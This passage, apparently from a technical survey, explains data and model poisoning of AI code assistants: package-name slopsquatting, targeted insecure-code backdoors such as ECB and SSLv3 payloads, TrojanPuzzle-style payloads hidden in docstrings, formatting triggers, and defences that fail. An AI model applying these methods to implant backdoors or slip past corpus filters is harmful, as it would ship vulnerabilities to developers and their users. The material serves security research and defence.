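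A backdoor complicates the first test because its trigger may also be in the files. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a certain file is open. If the file contains a similar insecure function, the model may just be copying it. If the only suspicious thing in the file is an odd product name in a comment, and a clean model doesn't react to that name, a backdoor is much more likely.

### Invented package names

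Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model's suggestions may include a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then register the name and upload malware under it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

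Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often models invent package names. In April 2026, he put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models and checked the packages they named against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, depending on the model. Spracklen and colleagues had earlier tested 16 models and found an average of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in Churilov's test, did about as well as the commercial ones.

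The attacker needs no access to the model's training or to the victim's computer. The attacker asks popular models many programming questions, collects the package names they invent and registers some of them. Registration is free, and Churilov estimates that a survey as large as his costs about $1,160 in model fees. When a developer later asks a similar question, the model may give the same name, and running the install command then fetches the attacker's package. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one registration could affect users of several companies' tools. Registry rules block some of these names. Four of the 16 shared npm names belong to a namespace that only the Ember project can use.

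So far, few people seem to have registered the package names that models invent. Of 2,282 such names, 25 appeared in the registries within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes reserve names to protect people. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites work by the security researcher Lanyado, who found that developers installed invented packages once someone had registered them.

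These tests did not cover agents that can look up packages. An agent that checks the registry would notice a name nobody has registered. But once an attacker has registered the name, the package will pass if the agent checks only that it exists.

### Whether to call these faults poisoning

All of this could reasonably be called poisoning. The model learns an accidental flaw in the same way as a planted one, and the user suffers the same harm. A definition that depends on intent is hard to apply, because often nobody can find out why a stranger published a bad file. Such a definition could also encourage a company to look for attackers while leaving far more numerous accidental flaws in its training data.

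The case against counting accidental flaws as poisoning is that an attacker can adapt. He can choose a rare trigger, target one company and rewrite his files until they pass a filter. Accidental flaws are not designed this way, and developers can find many of them with ordinary security tests. A broad definition would also make the word "poisoning" nearly useless, since it would cover every model trained on unvetted public code. The 40% rate of vulnerable programs that Pearce and colleagues measured would then look like evidence of an attack, although nothing in their study suggests one.

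The narrower meaning of poisoning is more useful for deciding whether someone has attacked a model, though the distinction need not matter when filtering a corpus. Slopsquatting is not poisoning in the narrower sense if the attacker only registers package names that models already invent. But if the attacker also publishes tutorials that recommend the package, and a later model learns the name from them, the attacker has poisoned that model's training data.

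## The first poisoning experiments on code completion

Before Copilot existed, researchers showed that planted code could change a completion tool's suggestions. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021) trained two completion models on public Python code and then made them recommend insecure settings. A preprint appeared in 2020, and the final version, with revised figures, followed in August 2021.

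Both models followed designs already used in products. One was a copy of Pythia, the system behind Microsoft's IntelliCode, and the other was a GPT-2 model like the one in Deep TabNine. The team trained on 2,800 of the 3,400 most-starred Python repositories that passed its filters and kept the other 600 for validation and testing. Training the GPT-2 model took about 12 hours on one graphics card.

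### What the attacker can reach

In the data poisoning attack that Schuster and colleagues describe, the attacker only publishes files in repositories that the tool's developer will collect. Developers of these early tools usually chose repositories by their GitHub stars, so the attacker's repositories need enough stars, real or fake, to be included. About 600 stars put a Python project among GitHub's top 5,000. Anyone can add stars by opening extra accounts, and several websites offered stars for sale.

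In model poisoning, the attacker controls part of the chain that trains or delivers the model, such as a cloud server or an outside supplier, and trains the finished model further on their own examples. This leaves fewer traces than tampering with the tool's code, because software companies usually record who wrote each line and have a colleague review it, but rarely keep such a history for a model's weights.

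Either way, the attacker can't change the victim's code or editor once the tool is in use, so he has to pick triggers that programmers will type on their own, such as the half-written line where they choose an encryption setting. For this reason, Schuster and colleagues said in their conference slides that the attacks are not backdoors, a term they reserve for attacks in which someone also tampers with the input. The attacks are backdoors under the wider definition, which doesn't depend on who supplies the trigger.

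### Three plausible payloads

The team called its payloads "baits". Each had to create a serious vulnerability and still look reasonable to the programmer.

- **ECB encryption.** The standard cipher AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, and the programmer must choose a mode, which determines how the blocks are combined. In ECB mode the program encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of text produce identical encrypted blocks and an eavesdropper can see the repetition. CBC, the usual choice in the team's examples, mixes each block with the one before. A program that uses ECB still encrypts and decrypts its messages correctly, so a test of whether it works won't reveal the problem.
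- **An obsolete SSL version.** SSL and its successor TLS protect internet connections. The setting `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` selects a version with known attacks that can steal passwords. The most common setting in Python code was `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, which despite its name allows only the newer TLS versions. The two differ by one character, and some of Python's own functions used SSLv3 by default until 2016.
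- **Too few password iterations.** A program that turns a password into an encryption key repeats a calculation many times to slow down anyone guessing passwords. The paper cites guidance from 2010 that recommends at least 1,000 repetitions. Cutting 10,000 repetitions to 10 makes each guess about a thousand times cheaper, but the resulting key looks just as random.

Programmers already made all three mistakes on their own. The slides also cite earlier experiments in which developers copied insecure answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. But Schuster's team didn't show the poisoned suggestions to any programmers, so the experiments measured only what the models suggested, not how much insecure code people would have accepted.

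### How planted files create the link

To create the poisoned files, the attacker takes ordinary files from popular projects and adds a line that selects the insecure option. The files must parse as valid Python, but the code doesn't have to work because nobody runs it during training. The files have little in common apart from the added line, so the model learns to complete a choice of encryption mode with ECB.

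The attack benefits from the rarity of code that selects an AES mode, which appeared in only about 2% of the 2,800 training repositories, or roughly 56. The attacker planted at least 800 files, so his examples probably outnumbered the genuine ones.

The planted files were still a small part of the corpus. Repositories in the test set with more than ten files had 94 files on average. If the training repositories were similar, the corpus held about 260,000 files, and the 800 planted files made up about 0.3% of it. For targeted data poisoning of GPT-2, the team planted 6,000 files per target, or about 2%.

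A model that wrote ECB after every mention of the encryption library would expose the attack, so most versions of the attack also included files that used the library's other features normally.

### Aiming at one project

The team also made the payload appear mainly in one project's files, and described this targeting as an entirely new type of attack on machine learning. Many projects repeat text at the top of their files that is rare elsewhere, such as a copyright notice, an author's name or the name of an internal module. To identify the target, a program collected such text from its files, discarded any also found in a random sample of other projects, and then repeatedly selected the text that appeared in the most files not yet covered.

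For vj4, a platform for programming contests, two module names covered 77% of the files. In another project, Sugar Tensor, one line with the author's email address covered 92% of the files. None of 1,000 files sampled from other repositories contained either project's identifying text. In 60% of more than 200 test repositories, up to three features covered over half the files when the program could use comments. Without comments, the share of repositories fell to 50%.

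The attacker then plants two sets of files. Files in the first set contain the target's identifying text followed by the insecure choice, while files in the second lack that text and contain a secure choice. Suppose each set has 800 files, with ECB in the first and CBC in the second, and the files are otherwise identical. A model that ignores the identifying text can do no better than give each mode a probability of 50%, for a penalty of 0.7 per file. A model that uses the text can bring the penalty close to zero, so training favours a model that suggests ECB to the target's developers and CBC to everyone else.

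The tests probably favored the attacker, because the team extracted the identifying text from the same files on which it measured the attack. A real attacker would have an older version of the project and would depend on new files containing the same identifying text. Copyright notices and core module names usually recur, so this seems a minor weakness.

### From 3.8% to 100%

One of the three case studies targeted basicRAT, a small research program for controlling another computer remotely. Its files open with a common line that states the text encoding, followed by a blank line and an empty comment. Few people would notice this opening, but only 0.1% of sampled files had it. Since 2% of repositories choose an AES mode, Schuster and colleagues estimated that, outside basicRAT, about two files per 100,000 repositories would both have this opening and choose an AES mode.

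The programmer has to choose an encryption mode in basicRAT's encryption function. Before the attack, the GPT-2 model gave CBC a probability of 91.7%, ECB 3.8% and CTR 2.6%. Afterwards, it gave ECB 100.0% and every other mode 0.0%. These figures are rounded and cover only the options that the encryption library offers, rescaled to add up to 100%.

The decryption function further down needs the same mode, and there the model generally repeats the programmer's first choice, including when that choice was an accepted suggestion.

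The other two case studies gave similar results. ECB rose from 3.8% to 100% in NetEase, a music downloader, and SSLv3 rose from 6.0% to 98.2% in Remi, a library for building web interfaces. In files from other projects, the average probability of the payload was lower than before the attack, because the contrasting examples had trained the model to prefer the secure choice. But the team had only four such files for each type of payload. A reviewer also noticed that basicRAT and NetEase already misused encryption in other ways.

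All three case studies used model poisoning, so they don't show what someone could achieve just by publishing files.

### Results from planted files alone

For data poisoning, the team added the planted files to the training corpus and trained the models from scratch. It then inserted the relevant half-written lines into real code files and recorded how often the payload was the model's top suggestion. Clean models ranked the payload first in at most 3.7% of the files. The table gives the percentages after the attacks, and "others" means files outside the targeted projects.

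| Model and payload | Data poisoning, untargeted | Data poisoning, target | Data poisoning, others | Model poisoning, target | Model poisoning, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 100.0 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 73.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 90.5 | 46.3 | 25.0 | 69.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-2, few iterations | 77.4 | 37.7 | 25.4 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 39.5 | 96.7 | 11.7 | 58.2 | 3.3 |

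Untargeted data poisoning worked very well on GPT-2, but limiting the attack to a chosen target was harder. With model poisoning, hardly anyone outside the target would have seen ECB as the top suggestion. With planted files alone, it came first in 49.5% of the target's files but also in 22.0% of other files. An attacker who can only publish code would therefore expose the payload to many people outside the target, any of whom might report it. The targeted data-poisoning results rest on only three repositories per payload, which may be why Pythia's 96.7% is higher than its result for model poisoning.

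Pythia never ranked ECB first after data poisoning, but the untargeted attack raised the share of files in which ECB was among its top five suggestions from 72.8% to 91.8%. Editors at the time usually displayed five suggestions.

Data poisoning barely affected general accuracy. The right answer was among the clean GPT-2 model's top five suggestions 92.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% to 92.9% for the poisoned versions. Model poisoning usually lowered GPT-2's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the largest drops were 1.6 points for GPT-2 and 2 points for Pythia.

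A general benchmark can miss damage to suggestions for a particular library, though. After data poisoning, the models' top suggestion for other features of the SSL library was right 29% of the time on average, down from 41%. In the targeted ECB attack on GPT-2, the same measure for the encryption library fell from 21% to zero. The team had left out the files that normally prevent such a drop, and says an attacker could put them back. A developer who tested security libraries separately might have noticed the drop.

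### The defences and their costs

Removing unusually large repositories from the corpus could exclude the planted files, which came to about 180,000 lines. Only 1.5% of repositories were at least that large, but repositories above that size contained about 42% of all the code in the corpus, so removing them would discard much of the training data. An attacker could also evade the filter by splitting the files among several smaller projects.

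An ordinary code-similarity tool failed to detect planted files that imitated a particular project. On average, it matched 42 lines between the target and the planted files, and 46 between the target and randomly chosen files. Schuster and colleagues say that searching for the target's rare identifying text should work better, but someone would have to do this for every possible target, including private projects.

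Extreme confidence isn't a reliable sign of poisoning either, because a clean model also predicts `np` after `import numpy as` with near certainty. The attacker can also mix secure examples into the poisoned data, which in one trial kept the model's confidence in the payload at around 50%.

The team then tried two general methods for finding poisoned training data from a model's internal activity. Activation clustering sorts files into two groups by the internal activity they produce and treats one group as poisoned. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which that activity varies most and removes the files that lie furthest along it. Both methods need known poisoned files for calibration, so the team gave them the attacker's own files, which a real defender would not have.

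The defenses still performed badly. The best result was for spectral signatures against the targeted SSL attack on Pythia, where the method caught every planted file but also flagged 17.8% of clean ones. In a corpus of 260,000 files, that would remove about 46,000 clean files. Against the targeted ECB attack on GPT-2, the same method flagged 82.7% of the planted files and 89.8% of the clean ones, so deleting files at random would have worked better.

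Fine-pruning repairs the model instead of the corpus. The defender disables the model's least active units, in this case 80% of those in its last layer, and then trains it further on trusted data. After untargeted data poisoning of GPT-2, this reduced the share of files in which ECB was the top suggestion from 100% to zero, though ECB stayed among the top five in 93.6% of files. Fine-pruning worked less well on Pythia, where the share of the target's files with SSLv3 as the top suggestion fell from 96.7% to 33.3%.

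Schuster's team considers fine-pruning a failure because accuracy fell by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia. That seems harsh for GPT-2, whose top five suggestions would miss the right answer about 10% of the time instead of 7%. Some companies might accept that to remove a known backdoor. Fine-pruning also requires a clean and representative dataset, which is hard to guarantee when the original training data came from strangers.

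The paper did not test static analysis, although the payloads appear openly in the planted files. A developer could scan for ECB and drop every file that uses it, planted or not. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) recreated this kind of attack with an insecure way of building web pages, and one existing rule in the scanner Semgrep found all the planted files.

Static analysis works when it has a rule for the payload. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) replaced secure code with insecure code that did the same job, left the English descriptions unchanged, and trained three newer models on the result. The static analyzer Semgrep missed some of the poisoned code and flagged some clean code. Activation clustering and spectral signatures again failed to separate poisoned code from clean code.

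### What carries over to Copilot

Copilot's first model differed from the ones in these experiments in size, training data and output. Codex had up to 12 billion weights, compared with a little over 100 million for GPT-2, and it learned from 54 million repositories, about 19,000 times as many as GPT-2 did in the experiments. If 1% of those repositories chose an AES mode, there would be at least 540,000 genuine examples, and 800 planted files would no longer outnumber them. The larger dataset may weaken a targeted attack less, because the attacker could still have written nearly all the files that carry one small company's header and choose an encryption mode.

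The poisoned models also chose one item at a time from a list that static analysis had already narrowed, while Copilot writes whole lines and functions. An attacker targeting Copilot therefore needs the model to produce every token of a longer payload, which is harder. But Copilot's grey text shows the programmer only one suggestion, whereas a list that puts ECB first may still show CBC just below it.

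Aghakhani and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, tested the attack under conditions closer to Copilot's. They used models with 350 million and 2.7 billion weights and payloads several tokens long. They poisoned 160 of the 80,000 fine-tuning files (0.2%) and counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten suggestions contained the payload. On average across four kinds of vulnerability, the attack succeeded on 41.88% of prompts with the smaller model and 35.42% with the larger one. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model's average was about 4%.

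Doubling the clean data halved the poisoning rate but only reduced the smaller model's figure to 36.25%, so the number of planted files may matter more than their share, at least over that range. However, these models were trained on the poisoned files during a short final stage. A user who sees one suggestion instead of ten would also encounter the payload less often.

OpenAI knew of the risk when it built Codex. Chen and colleagues cite Schuster's preprint and advise treating public training data as untrusted. They also asked Codex models to set up encryption. Although the researchers had not poisoned the training data, the models often chose clearly insecure settings, such as ECB mode or keys that were too short, so an ECB suggestion from Copilot would have been weak evidence of an attack.

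Copilot's completion model has changed since then. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a version trained on nearly 10 million repositories, with duplicates removed, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Removing duplicates could catch an attacker who reuses the same files, as Schuster's team did, if the filter also recognises near-copies. The reinforcement learning rewards code that compiles, fits the project and uses modern library functions. That would probably discourage SSLv3, but it might not discourage a low iteration count, which can be passed to a modern function.

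## Poison that data filters miss

The obvious way to keep insecure code out of a model is to run a vulnerability scanner over the training data and remove every file it flags. The scanner compares each program's text with a list of known mistakes, so it works best when the attacker writes the payload openly in ordinary code.

Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, tested the scanner Semgrep on plain poison for seven kinds of vulnerability. Each set had 2,800 planted files and 400 clean ones. For six of the seven, Semgrep flagged between 2,320 and 2,810 files. It flagged only 1,120 for path traversal, a flaw that lets a visitor read files outside the folder meant for them, because that rule also requires the visitor's text to reach the file path. The researchers knew the payloads when they wrote or extended five of the seven rules, so a defender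 who has to guess would probably do worse.

Improta ran Semgrep with general security rules, and it raised 91 false alarms on 1,200 clean samples. With 60 poisoned samples in the set, it caught 35 and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. With 240, it caught 149, a similar share. Poison in a real corpus would be much rarer. If 160 of 80,000 files were poisoned, then at the rates from the test with 60 poisoned samples, Semgrep would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 5,600 clean files. A developer can do without 7% of a corpus, so the 67 missed files are the bigger problem.

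### How developers clean a corpus

Most corpus cleaning is meant to keep out junk and repeated copies of the same file, and has little to do with security. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a current open pipeline in *UltraData-Code*. They started with about 192 million public GitHub repositories and kept only the latest version of each. They first dropped very large files, copied-in dependencies and files with too few letters, which left 7.8 billion files. They then rewrote licence notices, personal data and passwords in most kinds of source code, and removed files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines. Rewriting a licence notice might also destroy a trigger hidden in it. Removing near-copies then reduced the total to 3.98 billion files.

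To find near-copies, the pipeline breaks each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and computes 255 numerical fingerprints from them. The chance that two files agree on a given fingerprint is the Jaccard similarity *s* of their runs, the same overlap score that Copilot has used to find related passages. The pipeline sorts the fingerprints into 17 bands of 15, and a band matches only if all 15 agree, which has probability *s*¹⁵. For Python, it links two files if at least three bands match. Two files with a similarity of 0.9 therefore have a 71% chance of being linked, compared with 2% at 0.8.

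The pipeline keeps about half of each group of linked files, starting with those from the most-starred repositories. For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues kept only one file per group. An attacker who publishes 16 almost identical files would get about eight into the first corpus and one into The Stack v2. If the attacker varied the files enough, all 16 would get into both.

None of the cleaning steps for Tu's main corpus looks for vulnerabilities, or even for malware, which Lozhkov's team did remove.

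Other developers also filter code for quality. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes using a language model to assess files, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes using classifiers to keep only educational and well-documented code. A planted file with many helpful explanations could score well with these filters.

### Teaching code through comments

Scanners usually skip comments because the computer never runs them. They also tend to skip docstrings, the quoted text in which Python programmers describe what a function does. But a language model trains on both, and learns to predict the next token there as it does anywhere else.

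Aghakhani and colleagues used this to get poison past the scanner. One of their examples was a web application built with Flask, a Python library. Programmers normally display a page with `render_template`, which by default neutralises any code a visitor has typed into a form. The payload calls `jinja2.Template().render()` instead, which leaves that protection off, so one visitor's code may run in another's browser. This flaw is called cross-site scripting.

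The team took files that used the safe call, replaced it with the unsafe one, and put each whole file inside a docstring. If they had put only the unsafe call there, the model would have learned to suggest it only in docstrings. Because the surrounding code was there too, the model learned that the unsafe call follows that kind of code, and it also suggested the call when completing real programs.

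A defender who knows what payload to look for can catch the docstring attack by searching the whole file, including comments. Tu and colleagues also have a stricter version of their corpus that excludes files containing only comments. That rule might catch a file that is one long docstring, but an attacker could try to evade it by adding a short working function. Deleting all comments and docstrings would stop the attack completely, but it would also remove the text from which a model learns to connect English descriptions with code.

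### A payload with a word missing

TrojanPuzzle, the second attack by Aghakhani's team, also uses docstrings but never includes the whole payload. It relies on a word that the payload shares with the files it targets. Over 98% of the files that called `render_template` also had the word `render` in an import line, which loads part of a library. The attacker makes several copies of each poisoned file and, in each copy, replaces `render` in both the import line and the payload with the same random word. One copy might use `Home` and another `family`.

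A search for the unsafe call finds nothing in the poisoned files. But the model can predict these files better if it learns to copy the word from the import line into the payload. When a programmer's file has `render` in the import line, the model copies it and completes the unsafe call.

The team tested both hidden attacks on the same two models as the plain attack, again with 160 planted files among 80,000 (0.2%). Each set held 16 copies of each of ten originals. The four vulnerabilities were cross-site scripting, path traversal, SQL injection and an unsafe way of loading settings files that can run an attacker's code. They tested each vulnerability on 40 prompts from files kept out of training. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions contained the payload, averaged over the four vulnerabilities and three passes through the training data.

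| Attack | 350 million weights | 350 million weights, twice the data | 2.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain poison | 41.88 | 36.25 | 35.42 |
| Poison in docstrings | 41.25 | 34.79 | 34.58 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42 | 20.00 | 18.54 |

Moving the poison into docstrings barely lowered the attack's success rate, but hiding part of the payload roughly halved it. A model trained on plain poison only has to repeat a sequence it has seen. With TrojanPuzzle, it has to start the unsafe call and then copy the right word from the import line, and a mistake in either step spoils the payload. The reported rates somewhat overstate the success of all three attacks, because the team generated suggestions at three levels of randomness and reported the highest rate.

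Cross-site scripting was the hardest payload to teach. Its unsafe call appeared only seven times in the 18,310 repositories the team collected, while the call for path traversal, one of the two payloads that worked best, appeared 504 times. Longer training weakened the attacks, which surprised the researchers. For path traversal, TrojanPuzzle succeeded on 52.5% of prompts after two passes through the data but only 17.5% after ten.

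Rubel and colleagues found that a hidden payload can also fail because a model copies more text than the attacker intended. They tried to make models suggest only 20 repetitions when turning a password into a key, by training them to copy the "20" from the year in a copyright notice dated 2023. With 2% of the training files planted, the smallest model included the payload in 68% of its suggestions, but two larger models included it in only 2% and 19%. The larger models tended to write 2023 in full, which is above the recommended minimum of 1,000 repetitions. They had learned to copy from the notice, since they correctly copied random words placed there in 70% and 75% of suggestions. At the 0.2% rate Aghakhani's team had used, the trigger worked for only one of the three vulnerabilities Rubel's team tried.

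TrojanPuzzle also needs a word that appears in both the trigger and the payload. Rubel's team found no suitable trigger containing such a word for four of their seven vulnerabilities, so they taught the model a substitution rule. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called its embedding (φ). If the trigger contains token *a* and the payload needs token *b*, the attacker computes the difference *d* = φ(*b*) − φ(*a*). Each planted copy has a random token *w* in the trigger and, in the payload, a token whose embedding is close to φ(*w*) + *d*. A model that learns this rule will turn *a* into *b* when given the real trigger.

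The trigger was a licence comment found in 0.13% of files. When 2% of the training files were poisoned, the path traversal payload appeared in 64% to 77% of suggestions, depending on the model. The ECB encryption payload appeared in 57% and 69% of suggestions from the two smaller models but 13% from the largest, and the cross-site scripting payload never appeared in more than 1%. The attack is unreliable, but Semgrep did not detect any of the hidden payloads. Its few matches came from unsafe code already in the original files.

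CodeBreaker, a 2024 attack that Rubel and colleagues cite, uses a language model to rewrite insecure code so that scanners no longer recognise it.

### Formatting as a trigger

An attacker can disguise the trigger as well as the payload. In *Poison with Style*, published in May 2026, the trigger is the layout of the code. Many projects use a formatter, a program that adjusts spaces and line breaks to a fixed style without changing what the code does. In a sample of the top 100 Python repositories on GitHub, 68% required contributions to follow a style. The main experiments used the style of the formatter Yapf, so a developer who runs Yapf would set off the backdoor without typing anything unusual.

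In this model poisoning attack, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant, so the poison never passes through filters on the victim's own training data. The attacker first trains the model to tell five formatting styles apart in real programs, then trains it on insecure completions for code in the Yapf style and secure completions for other code.

The model that had learned improper input validation, which means failing to check what a user sends, wrote vulnerable code 90.9% of the time with the trigger and 5.8% of the time without it. Those rates come from real programs where that weakness could arise. The rates with and without the trigger were 95.2% and 9.5% for cross-site scripting, but only 35.3% and 1.1% for SQL injection. On randomly chosen programs, the rate for input validation with the trigger fell to 46.8%.

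The backdoor also made the models worse at programming. Their HumanEval scores fell from 85.4% to between 73.8% and 82.9%, depending on the weakness. A careful user could notice the drop by comparing the downloaded model with the original.

Planted files alone probably could not achieve the same result. When the researchers mixed the poisoned examples with the 100,000 real programs used to teach the styles, instead of training on the two sets separately, the trigger had little effect on the model. Planted files would make up a far smaller share of a public corpus.

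The backdoor was hard to remove once in place. Telling the model to avoid the weakness had almost no effect. Fine-tuning a smaller poisoned model on 8,000 secure programs reduced the trigger rate for SQL injection from 72.4% to 60.2% but did not reduce it for input validation. A method called SVEN cut the attack success rate to about 20%, largely because only 53% of the model's code still compiled. Reformatting a file in a different style before sending it to the model might help, although changing parts of the Yapf style only partly weakened the attack.

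### Looking for odd activity inside the model

If searching the text finds nothing, a developer can train a model on the suspect data and look for files that produce unusual activity inside the model. Spectral signatures, the outlier-detection method that failed against Schuster's attacks, did better in Rubel's tests. For all but one of the attacks, dropping 2% of the training files removed 56% to 66% of the poison, and most of the dropped files were poison. Dropping about 3% removed 80%. But the planted files were near-copies of only 40 originals, which probably made them easier to detect.

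Removing 56% of the poison may not be enough. It would reduce a poisoning rate of 2% to about 0.9%, and in Rubel's TrojanPuzzle-style test for path traversal, the attack worked almost as well at 1% as at 2%, with the payload in 64% of suggestions instead of 66%. At 0.2%, the payload appeared in 13% of suggestions, compared with 12% without the trigger, but the filter would have to remove nine out of ten planted files to reduce the rate from 2% to 0.2%.

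The method did much worse in Improta's experiment, where the poisoned samples had no special trigger. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, at its best it caught a quarter of the poisoned samples, and half of the samples it flagged were clean. Activation clustering, which sorts samples into two groups by the model's internal activity, was erratic even on clean data. One version flagged 61% of the clean samples and another flagged only 1%.

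Poor settings may explain some of these failures. According to *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, the settings used in earlier work were not the best choice in more than two-thirds of the attack scenarios tested. But a defender who doesn't know the attack has little information for choosing better ones.

Rubel and colleagues also looked for files that a clean model predicted unusually poorly, since the planted files contained random words. But a few odd words barely affect the predictability of a file with several hundred tokens or more. Dropping the 2% of files hardest to predict removed at most 3.18% of the poison, hardly better than deleting files at random.

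### Repairing the model with clean data

Fine-pruning, which disables a model's least active units and then trains it further on trusted code, gave very different results in two studies. Aghakhani's team tested it against the path traversal payload, using 10,000 clean files. After ten passes through those files, the plain attack's success rate fell from 80% of prompts to 55%, and TrojanPuzzle's fell from 55% to 25%. When the researchers added ten poisoned files to the trusted set, three passes did not help against either attack.

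In Rubel's tests, fine-pruning almost eliminated most of the attacks. For ECB encryption, it reduced the share of suggestions with the payload from 57% to 7%, about the same as without the trigger. The attack on password repetitions partly survived, though the share fell from 68% to 15%. The models' programming scores stayed about the same or improved slightly.

The amount of clean data probably explains much of the difference. Rubel's team used 3 GB of trusted code for the repair, about as much as in the original fine-tuning set. A developer with that much trusted code could have fine-tuned the model on it from the start and avoided the poison. Fine-pruning is more useful when the developer finds trusted code only later, or when someone else trained the model.

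### Choosing trusted sources

Developers can also be stricter about where their training code comes from. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) combined existing datasets with its own collection of code from GitHub repositories with at least ten stars. Rubel and colleagues put the price of a fake star at about $2, so reaching ten stars would cost an attacker about $20 per repository. A minimum of 600 stars would raise the price to about $1,200, but it would also exclude most honest projects. Stars are also weak evidence of safety, because a popular project can contain insecure code and a careful one can go unnoticed.

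Checking sources is more practical for fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller. A company can record who wrote each file and use only code that its own staff have reviewed.

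## Chat assistants and training on users' conversations

Reviewing every fine-tuning example is harder when some come from customers. Several companies train their chat assistants on users' conversations and on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Someone who wants to influence such a model may be able to do so by opening an account and chatting with it, without publishing any code.

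### How coding moved into chat

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Its model had been trained on code as well as prose, and programmers soon used it to write functions and explain error messages. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the HumanEval problems in one attempt, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 28.8% for the original Codex.

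At first programmers copied code back and forth between the browser and their editor. GitHub announced Copilot Chat in March 2023 and made it generally available in December. Cursor, an editor from the start-up Anysphere, came out the same year with chat built in. Chat has since begun to merge with the newer coding agents. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that it would combine Copilot Chat on its website and in its mobile app with Copilot's cloud agent in a single product.

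A base model given the prompt "Write a function that sorts these invoices by date" may continue with a second exercise, as if the sentence came from a worksheet, instead of writing the function. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers, fixes much of this.

Developers then train the model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the probability of a person preferring A to B is σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where *r* is the score and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the probability is 88%. These scores guide the reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments of early 2022, people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Customers had typed many of the requests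 in that training data into OpenAI's website.

Chat also requires a model that accepts long inputs, because the model keeps no record of earlier messages and the tool has to send them again with each new one. GPT-3.5 could take about 4,000 tokens when ChatGPT appeared, GPT-4 could take 8,000 or 32,000 depending on the version, and GPT-4 Turbo could take 128,000 by November 2023. Even 128,000 tokens is too few for a large project, so the tools also began searching the developer's code.

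### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks the assistant in her editor for a function that downloads last month's invoices from the company's billing server. Her project has 2,000 files. The tool has already cut them into passages and used an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts her request in the same way and ranks the passages by cosine similarity,

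cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The code that logs in to the billing server might score 0.8, and the code that sets the colours of a web page 0.1. Jaccard similarity, which Copilot used for inline completion, counts shared words. Cosine similarity can match "invoices" to a function called `get_bills`, although the two have no word in common.

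The tool puts the best passages into a prompt with the vendor's standing instructions, the file on her screen, the earlier messages and her request. The model then writes a reply, typically an explanation and a block of code. She can insert the code as it is or change it first. If she complains that it crashes when there are no invoices, the tool sends the model the whole exchange again with her complaint at the end.

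This means a backdoor's trigger can appear in more places: her own English sentence, something she wrote ten minutes earlier, or a passage that the search turned up. An attacker who can plant a passage in the searched collection may not need a backdoor at all. The payload can also be larger, since the reply may contain a complete function and a paragraph on why it is a good one. The exchange also leaves a record of what she asked, which code she kept and how she rated it.

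### Fewer public answers

Before ChatGPT, programmers who were stuck often asked for help on Stack Overflow. Within a week of the chatbot's release, the site temporarily banned answers written with it because too many looked plausible but were wrong. People still took their questions directly to ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months. They compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the chatbot was less useful at the time. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts.

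In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to its questions and answers. Users write these for free, under a licence that requires anyone who reuses them to credit the author. Some users did not believe a chatbot would do so, and they deleted their most popular answers or replaced them with protest messages. Moderators restored the originals and suspended some of the accounts.

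The protesters wanted people to notice, whereas an attacker would change only one setting in a popular answer, which is harder to spot. Stack Overflow has reasonable protection against this. It keeps old versions of each answer, and users with enough reputation points can vote an answer down or comment on what is wrong with it. A chat usually has only one reader, so no passing expert will object if the assistant suggests unsafe code.

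AI companies now hold many of the questions that programmers used to ask in public. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all collect users' conversations to improve their responses, and explains how to opt out.

### An attacker who can only give ratings

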